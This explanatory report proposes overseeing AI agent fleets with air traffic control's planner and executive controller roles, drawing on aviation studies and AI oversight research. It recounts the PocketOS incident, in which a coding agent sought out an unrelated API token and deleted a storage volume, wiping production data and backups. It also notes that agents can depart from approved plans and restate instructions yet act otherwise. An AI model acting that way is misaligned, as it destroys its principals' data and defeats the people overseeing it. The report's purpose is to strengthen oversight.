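# Tiered human oversight of AI agent fleets on the air traffic controller model

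## What the air traffic model proposes for overseeing AI agents

Tiered human oversight is a proposal to organise the people who supervise many AI agents the way air traffic control organises its controllers. Two controllers often share a busy block of airspace. One looks ahead and resolves problems before the aircraft arrive, while the other talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. Supervisors divide the airspace among more controllers when traffic grows and recombine it when traffic falls. The evidence for several parts of the proposal comes from aircraft, robots or driverless taxis rather than from AI agents.

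### Agents, fleets and overseers

An AI agent is software that accepts a goal in ordinary language, plans how to meet it and acts on the plan, such as by running code, editing files or logging in to websites. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides the typical agent into two parts. A large language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an "action layer" carries out the steps through tools and connected systems.

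Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from older automation: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." His example of something that is not an agent is a Kubernetes operator, a tool that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. It runs without a person at the controls, but a developer fixed its responses beforehand, and anyone can read them before switching it on. An agent plans its actions after it receives the goal and may revise the plan partway through. This complicates any scheme in which somebody checks plans in advance, because the agent may not follow the plan that the checker approved.

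An agent fleet is a group of AI agents working at the same time under one oversight team. The agents may work independently, or they may pass work along a chain, which introduces new kinds of failure. Passi and Singh mention agents that fail to ask another agent for information they need, and agents that pass on incomplete information. Foster observes that one person may manage to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. With that many, the overseer instead chooses which agents to look at and writes rules for when an agent should stop and ask.

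Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The five main interventions with AI agents are approving an action before the agent takes it, correcting the agent's plan or output, pausing the agent, stopping it altogether, and undoing what it has done.

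Commercial platforms already let people review an agent's actions before they run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options on Amazon's Bedrock Agents: the user can confirm a proposed action, or take back control and change its parameters or add context before it runs. Across platforms, an agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Approving actions one at a time is already proving hard to sustain. The same document cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that current ways of building and deploying agents degrade the overseer.

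Undoing is the least dependable of the five because some actions leave nothing to restore. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task. While working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched out an API token, a key that lets one program operate another, in a file unrelated to the task. The company lost its production database and the backups, and thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service. A stop button would have helped only if someone had been watching at that moment and understood what was about to happen. Passi and Singh make the same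 point about pause buttons.

### How controllers divide the work

A sector is a block of airspace managed by one controller team. In the United States, 22 control centers handle traffic over large multi-state regions. Each center divides its airspace by altitude as well as geography, so one sector can lie on top of another, according to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*. The amount of traffic a sector can take is limited by what a controller can keep in mind. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (2026) puts the typical load for one controller at 8 to 12 aircraft at once, with overwhelming peaks above 18. The count is only a rough guide to workload, because aircraft that are close together, converging or changing heading take more work than the same number on well-separated parallel tracks.

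Controllers normally work in pairs. According to *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the planner controller normally plans and the executive controller issues the instructions. In an example from SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, the executive notices that two aircraft will diverge after a certain point and wants to send one of them on a direct route so it can reach its requested altitude sooner. This needs the next sector's consent, so the planner calls the controllers there and gets it. The executive then waits until that aircraft has climbed above the other before clearing it onto the new route. In the United States, the executive's job roughly matches the radar position, and the planner's matches the radar associate position, or "D-side".

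Splitting means dividing one area of responsibility between two teams when load rises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats the sector, with one radar and one radar associate position, as the basic unit of the control room. The FAA's *Air Route Traffic Control Centers* lists traffic volume and traffic flow among the factors that determine a sector's size and configuration. Two smaller sectors give each team fewer aircraft to watch, but both teams must do some coordination for every aircraft that crosses the new border between them, so at some point further splitting no longer helps.

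When load falls, one person combines two roles, or one team combines two areas. This works because, under the FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, the tasks in a sector are the same whether one, two or three people are working it. A controller working alone on a quiet night still has to plan ahead and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. The document also makes the team as a whole responsible for the sector.

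A handoff explicitly transfers responsibility for an aircraft, or in the proposal an agent, from one overseer to another. Handoffs are meant to keep it clear at all times who is responsible for each aircraft. AVweb describes transfers between sectors as meticulously coordinated, often with adjustments to the flight before it reaches the boundary. Handoffs take time, and *Predictive Sectorization* points out that traffic surges and bad weather make them more frequent while leaving less time for decisions.

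### The proposal in four parts

Applied to AI agents, the model starts with a planner, a person or system that examines agents' plans, actions and outputs before the executive deals with them, settles conflicts, and decides what needs the executive's attention. This advance examination is called pre-screening. A planner might notice that two coding agents are about to rewrite the same module and hold one of them back, or might mark a plan for closer review because it touches a live database. In a stricter version, the filter, items that the planner clears never reach the executive. Aviation gives little support for this version, because the executive controller still speaks to the aircraft in the sector, however well the planner has prepared for their arrival. A filter would save much more of the executive's time, but any problem the planner missed would go through unseen.

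The person in the executive role watches live work and can correct, pause or stop an agent. This is easier in one respect than controlling aircraft in flight, because many agents can be paused with no harm beyond the delay. But an agent's situation is harder to take in than a radar picture because it is spread across a long record of steps, files and messages. Foster proposes an interface that briefly summarises each agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. Without something like this, the executive has no practical way to see what the fleet is doing.

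Explicit boundaries between fleets replace sector borders. Each agent belongs to one oversight team at a time, and a handoff moves it to another. Software has no geography, so somebody has to choose whether the boundary follows a code repository, a customer, a database or a set of permissions. The PocketOS deletion suggests that an organisational boundary is too weak unless the software enforces it. The task was routine and gave no sign that it would lead to a deletion, so a planner reviewing the plan beforehand would probably have approved it, and an executive would have had only moments to react. Credentials that worked only in the staging environment would have blocked the deletion without human review. Foster recommends this approach generally, with a small trusted mechanism outside the agent enforcing important limits so that a forbidden action cannot run whatever the agent proposes.

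The remaining rules cover combining roles when load is low. Keeping two people on each fleet at all hours is expensive. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, so a second person with nothing to do is a weak safeguard. Utilisation, the share of a person's working time that arriving tasks take up, is a natural measure for these rules. One person would hold both roles when utilisation is below one threshold, and the roles would separate again when it rises above another. If that did not bring enough relief, the fleet itself would split. Timing these changes may be harder than in aviation, because a developer can double the size of a fleet with one command, while control rooms have software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead.

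### Who has drawn on air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues offer the most detailed framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It separates an AI system's task from the oversight around it and divides that oversight into layers. Real-time overseers watch individual outputs and can halt, modify or override them before harm occurs. Systemic overseers, often developers, study how the system behaves over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The framework assigns roles rather than individuals, so one person may fill several, as when air traffic control combines positions.

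An appendix applies the framework to air traffic control, one of four domains alongside hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The AI tools predict trajectories, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. Controllers accept, modify or override the recommendations. Planning controllers coordinate handovers. Supervisors follow the load in each sector on a dashboard and merge or split sectors to even it out. In the systemic layer, engineers and developers review logged decisions for patterns of error, and compliance staff can demand evidence or suspend a system. Gaube and colleagues think the real-time layer could fail because of unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor or because of the controllers' workload. In their hiring case, they found a related danger that responsibility becomes diffused across two designated overseers. A planning controller and an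 executive controller who share a fleet of agents could face the same problem.

This template was completed on paper, and nobody tested it in an experiment. It also concerns AI tools used inside a control room, rather than a control room for overseeing AI agents. Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight, their main subject, may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that such systems may need guardrails in place before deployment. If they are right, the executive role is the weakest part of the proposal, and oversight depends more on boundaries and on work done in advance.

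*Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026) applies aviation practices to the supervision of coding agents, mostly its discipline about duty time, rest and paired work. Stephan Schwab, a consultant, had run several agents in parallel and found himself exhausted even though he looked idle on paper. For high-risk agent output, he proposes one paired supervision window of about two hours a day. The pair covers a single domain, accepts no interruptions and checks the design as well as whether the tests pass. They leave handoff notes on unresolved risks, assumptions and the conditions for rolling a change back, and they rotate out on time even when the work is going well. High-consequence output waits for the window, while low-risk items continue outside it.

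Two hours is close to a controller's normal stretch at the screen, which is one or two hours before a break, according to SKYbrary. But the controller returns after the break, and the sector stays staffed in the meantime. Schwab's plan works only where agent output can wait until the next day, which is usually true of proposed code changes but not of replies to waiting customers. He also does not divide the pair into a planner and an executive, and he gives no rules for splitting or combining. He suggests measures a company could use to judge the results, including defects that escape review and the share of changes that need rework within seven days of merging, but he reports no figures for any of them. He bases his case on his own experience and the analogy with aviation.

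PharmTech's *HITL and HOTL* (2026), an interview with Jason Bryant of the software vendor ArisGlobal, uses the comparison more loosely, to explain two styles of supervision in pharmaceutical work. In "human-in-the-loop" supervision, a person takes part in the decisions, while in "human-on-the-loop" supervision, a person watches and steps in when necessary.

### Whether anyone has tested it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of the full four-part model on AI agents. The closest work is *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface that helps one developer coordinate and monitor several coding agents. Its designers started from research on human supervisory control, the study of people who direct automated systems, rather than from air traffic control. Six participants across their two studies described the work in terms borrowed from managing people. Whether training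 in human management practices would make anyone better at supervising agents remains "an open empirical question", according to the paper. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a wider gap, with most work on overseeing AI consisting of either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests how well AI agents do the controller's own job, such as issuing clearances that resolve conflicts, so it is less closely related to overseeing AI agents than its title suggests. The tests left out resolving conflicts through coordination with adjacent sectors, though, which is a large part of a planner's job.

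*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating uncrewed-aircraft operations among other tasks, cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. That person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. Because there was only one supervisor, the studies do not show how much a planner could have reduced the workload.

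## Two controllers working one sector

The supervisor of 100 robots had no planner to hand work to. How much a planner could help an executive supervising AI agents depends on which tasks the executive can delegate.

### Who does what

According to SKYbrary, the executive works mainly by radio, issuing clearances (permissions to fly a certain route or level) and checking that pilots comply. The planner works mainly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors and the users of reserved airspace on the conditions under which aircraft will enter and leave. The executive normally follows the planner's plan for resolving conflicts, but can discuss and change it.

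The two controllers have equal authority unless local procedures specify otherwise, unlike in a cockpit, where the pilot in command makes the final decision and answers for it. Since the executive is the one who talks to the pilots, a plan that the executive doubts effectively goes no further until the two controllers have discussed it.

The FAA divides the two roles less sharply. Its manual lists ensuring separation and initiating control instructions under both positions. The radar controller works the radios, while the radar associate works the interphones (the voice lines between controllers) and listens to the radio when nothing is more urgent. The associate may accept a handoff for the radar controller but must tell the radar controller immediately. A pair overseeing agents would need the same rule, because if the planner widened an agent's permissions without telling the executive,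 the executive would be watching for the wrong things.

Because their duties overlap, the controllers can check each other. Under what SKYbrary calls the four-eye principle, each tries to follow what the other is doing, so the planner may catch a mistake in a clearance and the executive may spot a need for coordination that the planner missed. SKYbrary says these checks often work well as a barrier against accidents, but are not, and cannot formally be, part of either controller's duties. The benefit therefore depends on spare attention, which runs short when both controllers are busy.

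Shared work also raises the question of blame. In the 2014 edition of its manual, the FAA explained that the team concept was not meant to make the team accountable for one member's actions if an accident occurred. Gaube and colleagues worry that responsibility becomes diffused between two overseers, so a company that puts two people in charge of a fleet of agents would also have to state explicitly who is accountable.

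### Flight IVB995

SKYbrary describes an imaginary flight, IVB995, passing through a sector. Flight levels are altitudes in hundreds of feet, so level 320 is roughly 32,000 feet. IVB995 will enter at level 320, its pilots want to climb to level 400, and it will leave over a point called FIREX.

Before IVB995 arrives, the planner sets its exit level at 380, because ABC123 is already cruising at level 400 and will leave over the same point. DJK0905 will also cross the route at level 360, which IVB995 has to climb through, so the planner advises the executive to clear IVB995 only to 340 at first. The exit level is a condition for the handover to the next sector, while the stop at 340 is a precaution inside this one, and the controllers later lift the two limits in different ways.

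When the crew calls in, the executive confirms that they still want level 400 and clears them to 340. A few minutes later, the executive sees that the aircraft is climbing fast enough to continue to 380 and raises this with the planner, who agrees. The executive then asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep climbing at that rate, and clears it to 380 only after the pilot confirms.

The direct route described earlier comes next. The executive proposes it, the planner agrees it with the next sector, and the executive uses it once IVB995 has climbed above DJK0905. Level 400 comes last, once IVB995 and ABC123 are safely apart.

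The planner's first plan was cautious because they could not know how fast the aircraft would climb. This caution did little harm, since the executive could see the actual climb and the two controllers could agree a new limit in a short conversation. If lifting the limit had taken an hour and a form, the caution would have done much more harm, and the planner would have been under pressure to set a loose limit from the start.

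### An agent and a shared database table

The same sequence might occur with software, as in this invented case. A coding agent is assigned to tidy a company's customer database. The customers table holds each address as a single line of text. The agent plans to add separate columns for street, city and postcode, copy the data across and delete the old column. Another team runs an invoicing agent that reads the old column every night.

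The planner sets two conditions before the agent starts. The job must leave the old column intact because the invoicing agent still needs it. Like the exit level of 380, this condition protects a neighbour. The agent may also work only on a copy at first, because a bulk import is writing to the table until about noon and restructuring the table before then could block the import. This restriction corresponds to the initial climb to 340.

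The agent's instructions include this limit, and its login enforces it. The agent can read the live table and write to the copy, and the database refuses everything else. The executive watches the commands that reach the database and the number of rows they change. The executive also watches for signs that the agent is looking for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did.

By eleven o'clock the import has finished early, and the converted addresses in the copy match the originals. The executive suggests moving to the live table. The planner checks that no other job needs the table in the next hour, and together they expand the login's permissions so the agent can add and fill the new columns but not delete anything. The executive notices that the invoicing agent uses the address in only one query, which would be easy to change. The planner asks the invoicing team to switch that day, and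 it agrees. The executive waits until a test run produces correct invoices from the new columns, confirms that the backup restores properly, and only then allows the agent to delete the old column.

The flight has no equivalent of the backup check, because an aircraft that has reached level 400 can descend again. A deleted column can be restored only if someone kept a usable copy. With agents, the last limit lifted may be the one that guards against permanent damage, so lifting it needs the most care.

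### Every aircraft still reaches the executive

The planner prepared for IVB995, but the flight stayed in the executive's view throughout. Its crew called in on the executive's frequency, and the executive issued every change of level. According to SKYbrary, the planner's aim is that the executive should meet no surprises. The planner does not approve the easy flights and remove them from the executive's screen.

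Looking at an aircraft takes little enough time to allow this. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) reviews a model that the FAA used to estimate how many controllers each sector needed. The model assumed that the lead controller, the American counterpart of the executive, monitors every flight, including those that cruise straight through. It allowed 0.2 to 0.8 seconds of monitoring for each minute a flight spent in the sector. Since flights typically cross in less than 15 minutes, monitoring one for its whole crossing would take at most about 3 to 12 seconds. The reviewing committee distrusted many of the model's task times, which relied heavily on expert judgement, but even if monitoring took several times as long, it would be a small burden.

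Catching up with an agent takes far longer, because the executive has to read what it has been doing. If the executive spent one minute on each agent every 15 minutes, 15 agents would leave no time for intervening. This difference in time is largely why filters are tempting.

It also limits what a planner can achieve. According to the Transportation Research Board, a pair handles more traffic than one controller because the associate takes over processing flight plans and organising the flow, so the lead controller can spend all the available time on the tasks that every flight requires. Once those tasks fill the lead controller's time, the sector is at capacity, even if the associate has time to spare. An agent fleet with a planner and no filter would reach its limit in the same way.

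In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, Finck describes "flight-centric" control, a design that abolishes sectors and gives each controller a set of flights to follow across a large area. Merging six sectors could put 60 to 90 aircraft on one display, so software hides those that have no bearing on the controller's own flights. A filter that clears an agent's actions without showing them to the executive responsible for that agent would go much further, because the aircraft hidden in Finck's example are other controllers' responsibility.

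### Translating the duties

Keeping aircraft apart is easier to define than keeping agents apart. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives the separation standard for US en route airspace as 5 miles horizontally or, depending on altitude, 1,000 or 2,000 feet vertically. Because the standard is numerical, software can calculate when two aircraft are about to breach it. According to Finck, a tool that checks clearances gives five to eight minutes' warning, and the last-resort alert gives one to two. Agents have no common measure of distance. A database can detect that two agents are writing to the same row, but it is much harder to detect that two changes in different files, each of which passes its tests, will break the product when combined. To detect that kind of conflict, the planner has to understand what both agents are trying to do.

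Planning ahead is also harder with agents. The planner could work on IVB995 early because its route and requested level were already known. Pilots sometimes depart from expectations. The National Research Council mentions crews who climb through their assigned level, and flights that ask for a different one to find better winds or avoid turbulence. But an aircraft can only move so far in a minute, whereas an agent can depart from its plan within seconds. The planner therefore does better to approve what an agent may access or change than its list of steps. Software can enforce that limit, while a controller can tell a pilot to stop at level 340 but cannot make the aircraft incapable of climbing past it.

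Controllers give pilots instructions in standard phrases, and pilots read them back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. But readbacks are sometimes wrong, controllers sometimes fail to notice, and the National Research Council adds that a busy controller may talk too fast for the pilot to follow. Instructions to agents have no standard wording. "Leave the live data alone" might forbid only changing the data, or reading it too. An agent can restate an instruction correctly and still act otherwise, so its readback is weaker evidence than a pilot's. But written instructions cannot be misheard, and the planner can read exactly what the executive sent.

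A small set of commands might be enough for most of the work. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025), a simulation study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), some controllers could send aircraft basic instructions as data messages, covering level, rate of climb or descent, heading, turns, direct routes, speed and radio frequency changes. Controllers who had these messages spoke to pilots for less than a minute on average in a 47-minute run. An oversight console for agents could similarly offer a few fixed commands, such as "read only", "work on a copy" or "ask before deleting", each tied to a permission that software enforces. The console would keep free text for unusual cases.

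To check compliance, an executive needs a view of events that is independent of the agent's own reports. Primary radar gives controllers such a view because it detects an aircraft whether or not the aircraft's equipment reports anything. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the log of the system it is acting on. In the invented case, the database's record of commands would be better evidence than the agent's summary of its progress.

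The executive's job is easier than a controller's because the executive can pause agents. An aircraft in flight has to keep moving, so a controller can at most put it in a hold. According to the National Research Council, the main method is to keep aircraft on the ground until there is room for them. Holding them in the air uses more fuel, is less safe and gives controllers extra work. The executive can stop most agents at once and deal with several problems one after another, which a controller facing several conflicts cannot do.

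But a pause can also cause problems. If the executive stops an agent halfway through restructuring a table, the table may stay locked, and the invoicing agent will have to wait too. After an hour, the paused agent's information may be out of date, and the planner may need to repeat the checks before the agent resumes. Controllers also usually have minutes of warning before a conflict between aircraft, whereas the PocketOS deletion gave almost none. For actions like that, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on a pause.

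The planner for an agent fleet may be a program. It could compare every instruction from the executive with the agreed limits without losing concentration or being interrupted. The executive would also have to check the program's work, and could do so only by looking at some of the underlying evidence. If both rely on the same summary of an agent's activity, both will miss whatever it omits. Equal authority is also hard to preserve, because a program cannot be held accountable for a decision. The company would have to decide which of the executive's instructions the program may block.

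### What the second controller adds

Several of the benefits are hard to count. EUROCONTROL's *Study Report on Selected Safety Issues for Staffing ATC Operations* (2006), from the European air traffic management organisation, followed fatal accidents at Linate and Überlingen. It lists the hazards of leaving one person at a position: too many tasks, distractions, errors nobody else notices, and no replacement if the controller falls ill. It adds that controllers who work alone have fewer chances to learn from colleagues. The list came from interviews, some of them with air navigation providers, and from the project group's operational experience, so it doesn't show how often each hazard leads to an incident.

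Past errors suggest that a second controller could be useful in quiet periods too. Rodgers (1993), in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control*, analyzes about 2,000 errors at US en route centers from 1985 to 1988, most of them losses of separation. Staff had rated the traffic as less complex than average in 25% of cases and as average in another 39%. Problems with coordination, the planner's speciality, contributed to 30% of all the errors and to 42% of those at the lightest traffic loads. The database did not record how much time controllers spent in light and heavy traffic, so these shares cannot be converted into error rates. The National Academies' *The Federal Aviation Administration's Approach for Determining Future Air Traffic Controller Staffing* (2014) still described the understanding of how staffing relates to accidents and incidents as limited.

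The DLR simulation directly compared one controller with two by having seven controllers from Germany and Austria work a sector over north-west Germany, both alone and as part of a pair. Traffic was at either 40% or 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum number of aircraft allowed in it over a set period. The researchers added complications such as communication failures, sick passengers and pilots asking for different flight levels.

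Aircraft came too close together seven times, six of them in the heavier traffic. All seven cases occurred with two controllers on duty, although the difference from controllers working alone was not statistically significant. The lone controllers had six additional support tools, including one that repeatedly highlighted conflicts, and they could send data messages to every aircraft. In heavy traffic, the executive in a pair spent 22% of the time talking to pilots, compared with 2% for a controller working alone. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the planner from the effect of the tools, because the pairs used older equipment.

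In light traffic, aircraft left the sector at the wrong level 5.8 times per run with one controller and 4.3 times with two. The conflict-highlighting tool did not cover exit levels, and *Increased Safety* suggests that a planner could have caught such errors. In heavy traffic the order reversed, with 9.3 errors for one controller and 10 for two. Neither difference was significant. All these counts are higher than they would be in real operations, because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected.

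The findings on workload conflict. During the runs, controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 each time a prompt appeared, which was every three minutes. Ratings did not differ significantly between one controller and two, but controllers working alone answered faster, taking 6.6 seconds on average against 8.3 for those in pairs. A quick answer can indicate a lighter load, but controllers in pairs may have been talking to each other when the prompt appeared. Hunger and Materne repeated the comparison in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (2025), with twelve controllers and traffic above 80% of capacity. The ratings again did not differ significantly, but this time controllers working alone took longer to answer. A 10% increase in traffic raised workload by 14% in pairs and by 10% for controllers working alone, who again had extra support from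 the system.

A machine may eventually do some of the planner's work. DLR has built a digital controller that can take on certain tasks independently. In simulations, a person working with it handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). This result concerns capacity and doesn't show whether the machine notices a human partner's mistakes as well as a second person would.

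A more informative experiment for agent oversight would compare one overseer with two, each with and without the new tools. It should count the harmful actions that overseers missed as well as time spent, since a planner might improve one without the other. It would also need to cover quiet periods, when a lone overseer may be bored rather than overloaded.

The gain in capacity from a second controller is uncertain. The Transportation Research Board found that the FAA's model left out the second controller's tasks. The model's developers originally assumed, after consulting experts, that a sector needed a second controller when the lead controller's tasks exceeded 600 seconds in 15 minutes. *Increased Safety* cites an earlier assumption that a second controller raises a sector's capacity by 60%. At that rate, adding a second person to oversee an agent fleet would allow it to grow from, say,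 10 agents to 16. Two people working separately could oversee 20, if dividing the fleet created no extra coordination. Pairing them would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented enough errors, or if the second person supported more than one lead.

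## One planner serving two executives

Each executive normally has their own planner. In multi-sector planning, two executives working neighbouring sectors share one planner, so the two sectors need three controllers instead of four. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, developed the idea, and the UK provider NATS helped test it.

Sharing a planner only slightly changes how many agents a team can oversee. Suppose again that one person can oversee 10 agents alone and 16 with a planner's help. Two executives sharing a planner could then oversee 32, against 30 for three people working separately. If sharing cut the capacity a planner adds to each executive from 60% to 50%, the advantage would disappear. On capacity alone, the case for sharing depends on how much help each executive loses when the planner's attention is divided.

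### The boundary between the two sectors

When two sectors share a planner, one person handles both sides of the agreement on the level at which a flight crosses between them. eATM Portal's *Multi-Sector Planning En-route*, an entry in the European master plan for air traffic management, treats entry and exit coordination as unnecessary inside the planner's area. The planner still coordinates with surrounding sectors.

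This arrangement removes the conversation but not all of the work behind it. In the version that NATS simulated, every flight still had an explicit entry and exit level for each executive's sector, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) on en route teams. A standing agreement often sets the level. Where none applies, the planner has to choose one that suits both executives.

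If the planner had also covered the next sector, nobody would have needed to telephone for consent to IVB995's direct route. The planner would still have had to check the new route against the traffic there and make sure the second executive knew about it. According to eATM Portal, there should be slightly more direct routes when adjacent sectors share a planner.

The planner handles traffic in two sectors and needs better tools to keep up. Conflict detection predicts where aircraft will fly and lists the pairs that may come too close. A what-if function lets the planner test a new level or route on the screen and see the conflicts it would cause before the executive instructs the pilot. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing* also covers electronic coordination between sectors and monitoring of whether flights keep to their clearances.

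### The London simulation

SESAR calls the version with explicit levels at every border "Co-ordinated Boundaries". NATS tested it in a full-scale simulation with eight controllers from its London centre. They worked in teams of one planner and two executives, in several configurations drawn from nine London sectors. Some sectors were high-level en route sectors, and others fed the crowded airspace around the airports. The executives had the software that the London centre already used daily, and NATS added a set of planning tools.

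The teams controlled high levels of traffic satisfactorily. The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that three people could safely work significant traffic in two sectors if the planner had suitable support. This is the best evidence for sharing a planner, because working controllers handled realistic traffic. But the final report describes the traffic and workload in words and does not count aircraft or losses of separation. Eight controllers are also too few to reveal a modest change in accident risk.

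The simulation made heavy demands on the planning tools. A less sensitive tool wastes less of the planner's time on harmless pairs of aircraft, but it misses more real conflicts, and the planner has no reason to look for a conflict the tool hasn't flagged. The SESAR Joint Undertaking found that balancing these problems requires accurate predictions of each flight's path and rules for sending each warning to the right controller. Those rules may have to reflect the procedures of a single sector. The result doesn't support giving a planner a second executive without such tools.

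### More than two executives

The project ran out of time to simulate larger teams and did not measure the point at which a planner would become overloaded. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expected that one planner might manage three or four executives, depending on the airspace. It judged that coordinating the inner sectors would become unsustainable for one person beyond that number, except in airspace where flights follow such regular patterns that standing agreements settle most crossings.

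The number of possible borders helps explain the judgement. Two sectors share one border, three can share up to three, and four up to six, though geography usually keeps the number lower. Agent fleets have no such geographic limit, because any two may use the same database.

Each additional executive sharing a planner saves less than the one before. With one planner per executive, each sector needs two controllers. Sharing a planner between two executives reduces this to 1.5, between three to 1.33, and between four to 1.25. The figure can never fall below one however many executives share the planner, so the first step captures half of the possible saving. An organisation overseeing agents would have little reason to rush beyond two executives per planner.

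### Coordinating only when there is a problem

A second version, Collaborative Control, is meant to remove the planner's limit by dropping routine agreements at the inner borders. Several sectors form one area with one planner. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Improving flight efficiency by addressing airspace constraints* explains that executives can give aircraft instructions that reach beyond their own sectors. They coordinate only when they need to resolve a conflict, so they must be able to see more than their own traffic. The eATM Portal specifies a system that shares flight and conflict information across the inner borders under defined rules.

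The first test was a table-top exercise in Barcelona in December 2013. For five days, three controllers played executives, one played the planner and another played the pilots, moving model aircraft over a map. Two experts stood in for the software and wrote its warnings on whiteboards. The traffic included holiday flights that arrive and depart in bunches because tour operators use Palma as a hub and synchronise them there.

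The SESAR Joint Undertaking took the exercise as proof that the concept was feasible, but drew no conclusions about capacity or efficiency because no real system was involved. The exercise showed how much the controllers' decisions depended on predictions they could trust. It could not show how often real software would raise false alarms, because people writing on a whiteboard took the software's place.

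The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) on terminal airspace, the airspace around airports, describes a later simulation as the first to run Collaborative Control in real time with supporting software. Traffic was of medium density and complexity, and the researchers collected only qualitative results. Controllers confirmed that aircraft could reach their exit levels with fewer clearances and that one planner could support several executives.

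The SESAR Joint Undertaking also recommended work on reducing false alarms as traffic becomes denser. False alarms matter more under Collaborative Control than under Co-ordinated Boundaries, because the team relies on the software or an executive's own scan to identify crossings that need attention. Under Co-ordinated Boundaries, which uses explicit levels, somebody has already considered each crossing before the aircraft gets there.

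Spain's air navigation provider, ENAIRE, later tried different staffing arrangements. *Controller Tools and Team Organisation for the Provision of Separation*, a summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, reports that the planner needed to help find and resolve risks across the whole area, while the executives could carry out their other tactical tasks without the planner. Dropping the routine agreements therefore removed the planner's easier decisions and left the difficult ones, which are also the most likely to arise at the same time.

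### A planner outside the sector team

In the third version, the planner belongs to no sector team. The Extended ATC Planner, which the French provider DSNA developed, sits at a central position with a display that shows predicted flights up to two hours ahead. The planner looks for hotspots, where traffic will become too heavy or too complex, and proposes changes to particular flights before they arrive. Sector controllers receive the proposals as electronic messages.

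DSNA tried this in live operations. Controllers found the proposals compatible with their workload and easy to carry out, because the planner had already made sure they were conflict-free. The SESAR Joint Undertaking also reports less delay and slightly fewer total controller hours. It cautions that weather, staffing and the state of the equipment vary between live trials, so these gains are less certain than the controllers' opinions of the tool.

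Part of the relief came from using messages, which controllers could answer when they had a moment. Under the earlier paper method, a flow manager stood beside them and waited for an answer. A shared planner for agents could send non-urgent questions to executives in the same way. A central planner could also spread out the day's database migrations so that no two overlap. But a planner working two hours ahead can do little for an executive who needs a decision in the next minute.

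### Moving the boundary to balance the load

In a later SESAR design, the shared planner can also move the border between the two executives' sectors. When one sector is filling up and the other is quiet, the less busy executive takes over some of the airspace. Unlike splitting a sector, this needs no extra staff.

SESAR's partners ran tests of the new position that included a gaming exercise and a real-time simulation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports more predictable flights, lower fuel burn and fewer total staff hours. It attributes these benefits to the position as a whole, so it is unknown how much the movable border contributed. It also notes that the arrangement does not suit every sector at every traffic level. According to CORDIS, controllers in a first validation near terminal airspace showed interest, and the project found no major obstacle to introducing the position.

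With agents, moving the boundary would mean reassigning some of them from one executive to the other. Suppose the first executive's fleet is restructuring the customer database, the second's maintains the invoicing system, and a failed import ties up the first executive. The planner could move six of that executive's agents to the second, but at a minute of reading per agent, the second executive would spend six minutes catching up. The first would probably also have to stop and answer questions while still dealing with the failed import.

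It would be easier to leave the running agents where they are and send new tasks to the less busy executive. This takes effect slowly, because an agent may work on one task for hours, so the planner would need to act on a forecast of the load before either executive was overloaded. If both were already busy, moving the boundary between them would only change which of them had too much to do.

The shared planner also needs a fallback for software failures, because a planner who needs tools to serve two executives will be overloaded as soon as the tools stop. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects providers to write new procedures for such failures. For agent fleets, the simplest fallback would be to start no new tasks until the tools work again or a second planner arrives.

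### Where controllers use it

The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists implementations of the one-planner, two-executive arrangement in Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden. The UK is not on the list, despite the London simulation. The SESAR catalogue also marks the version with movable borders as deployed, but gives no locations.

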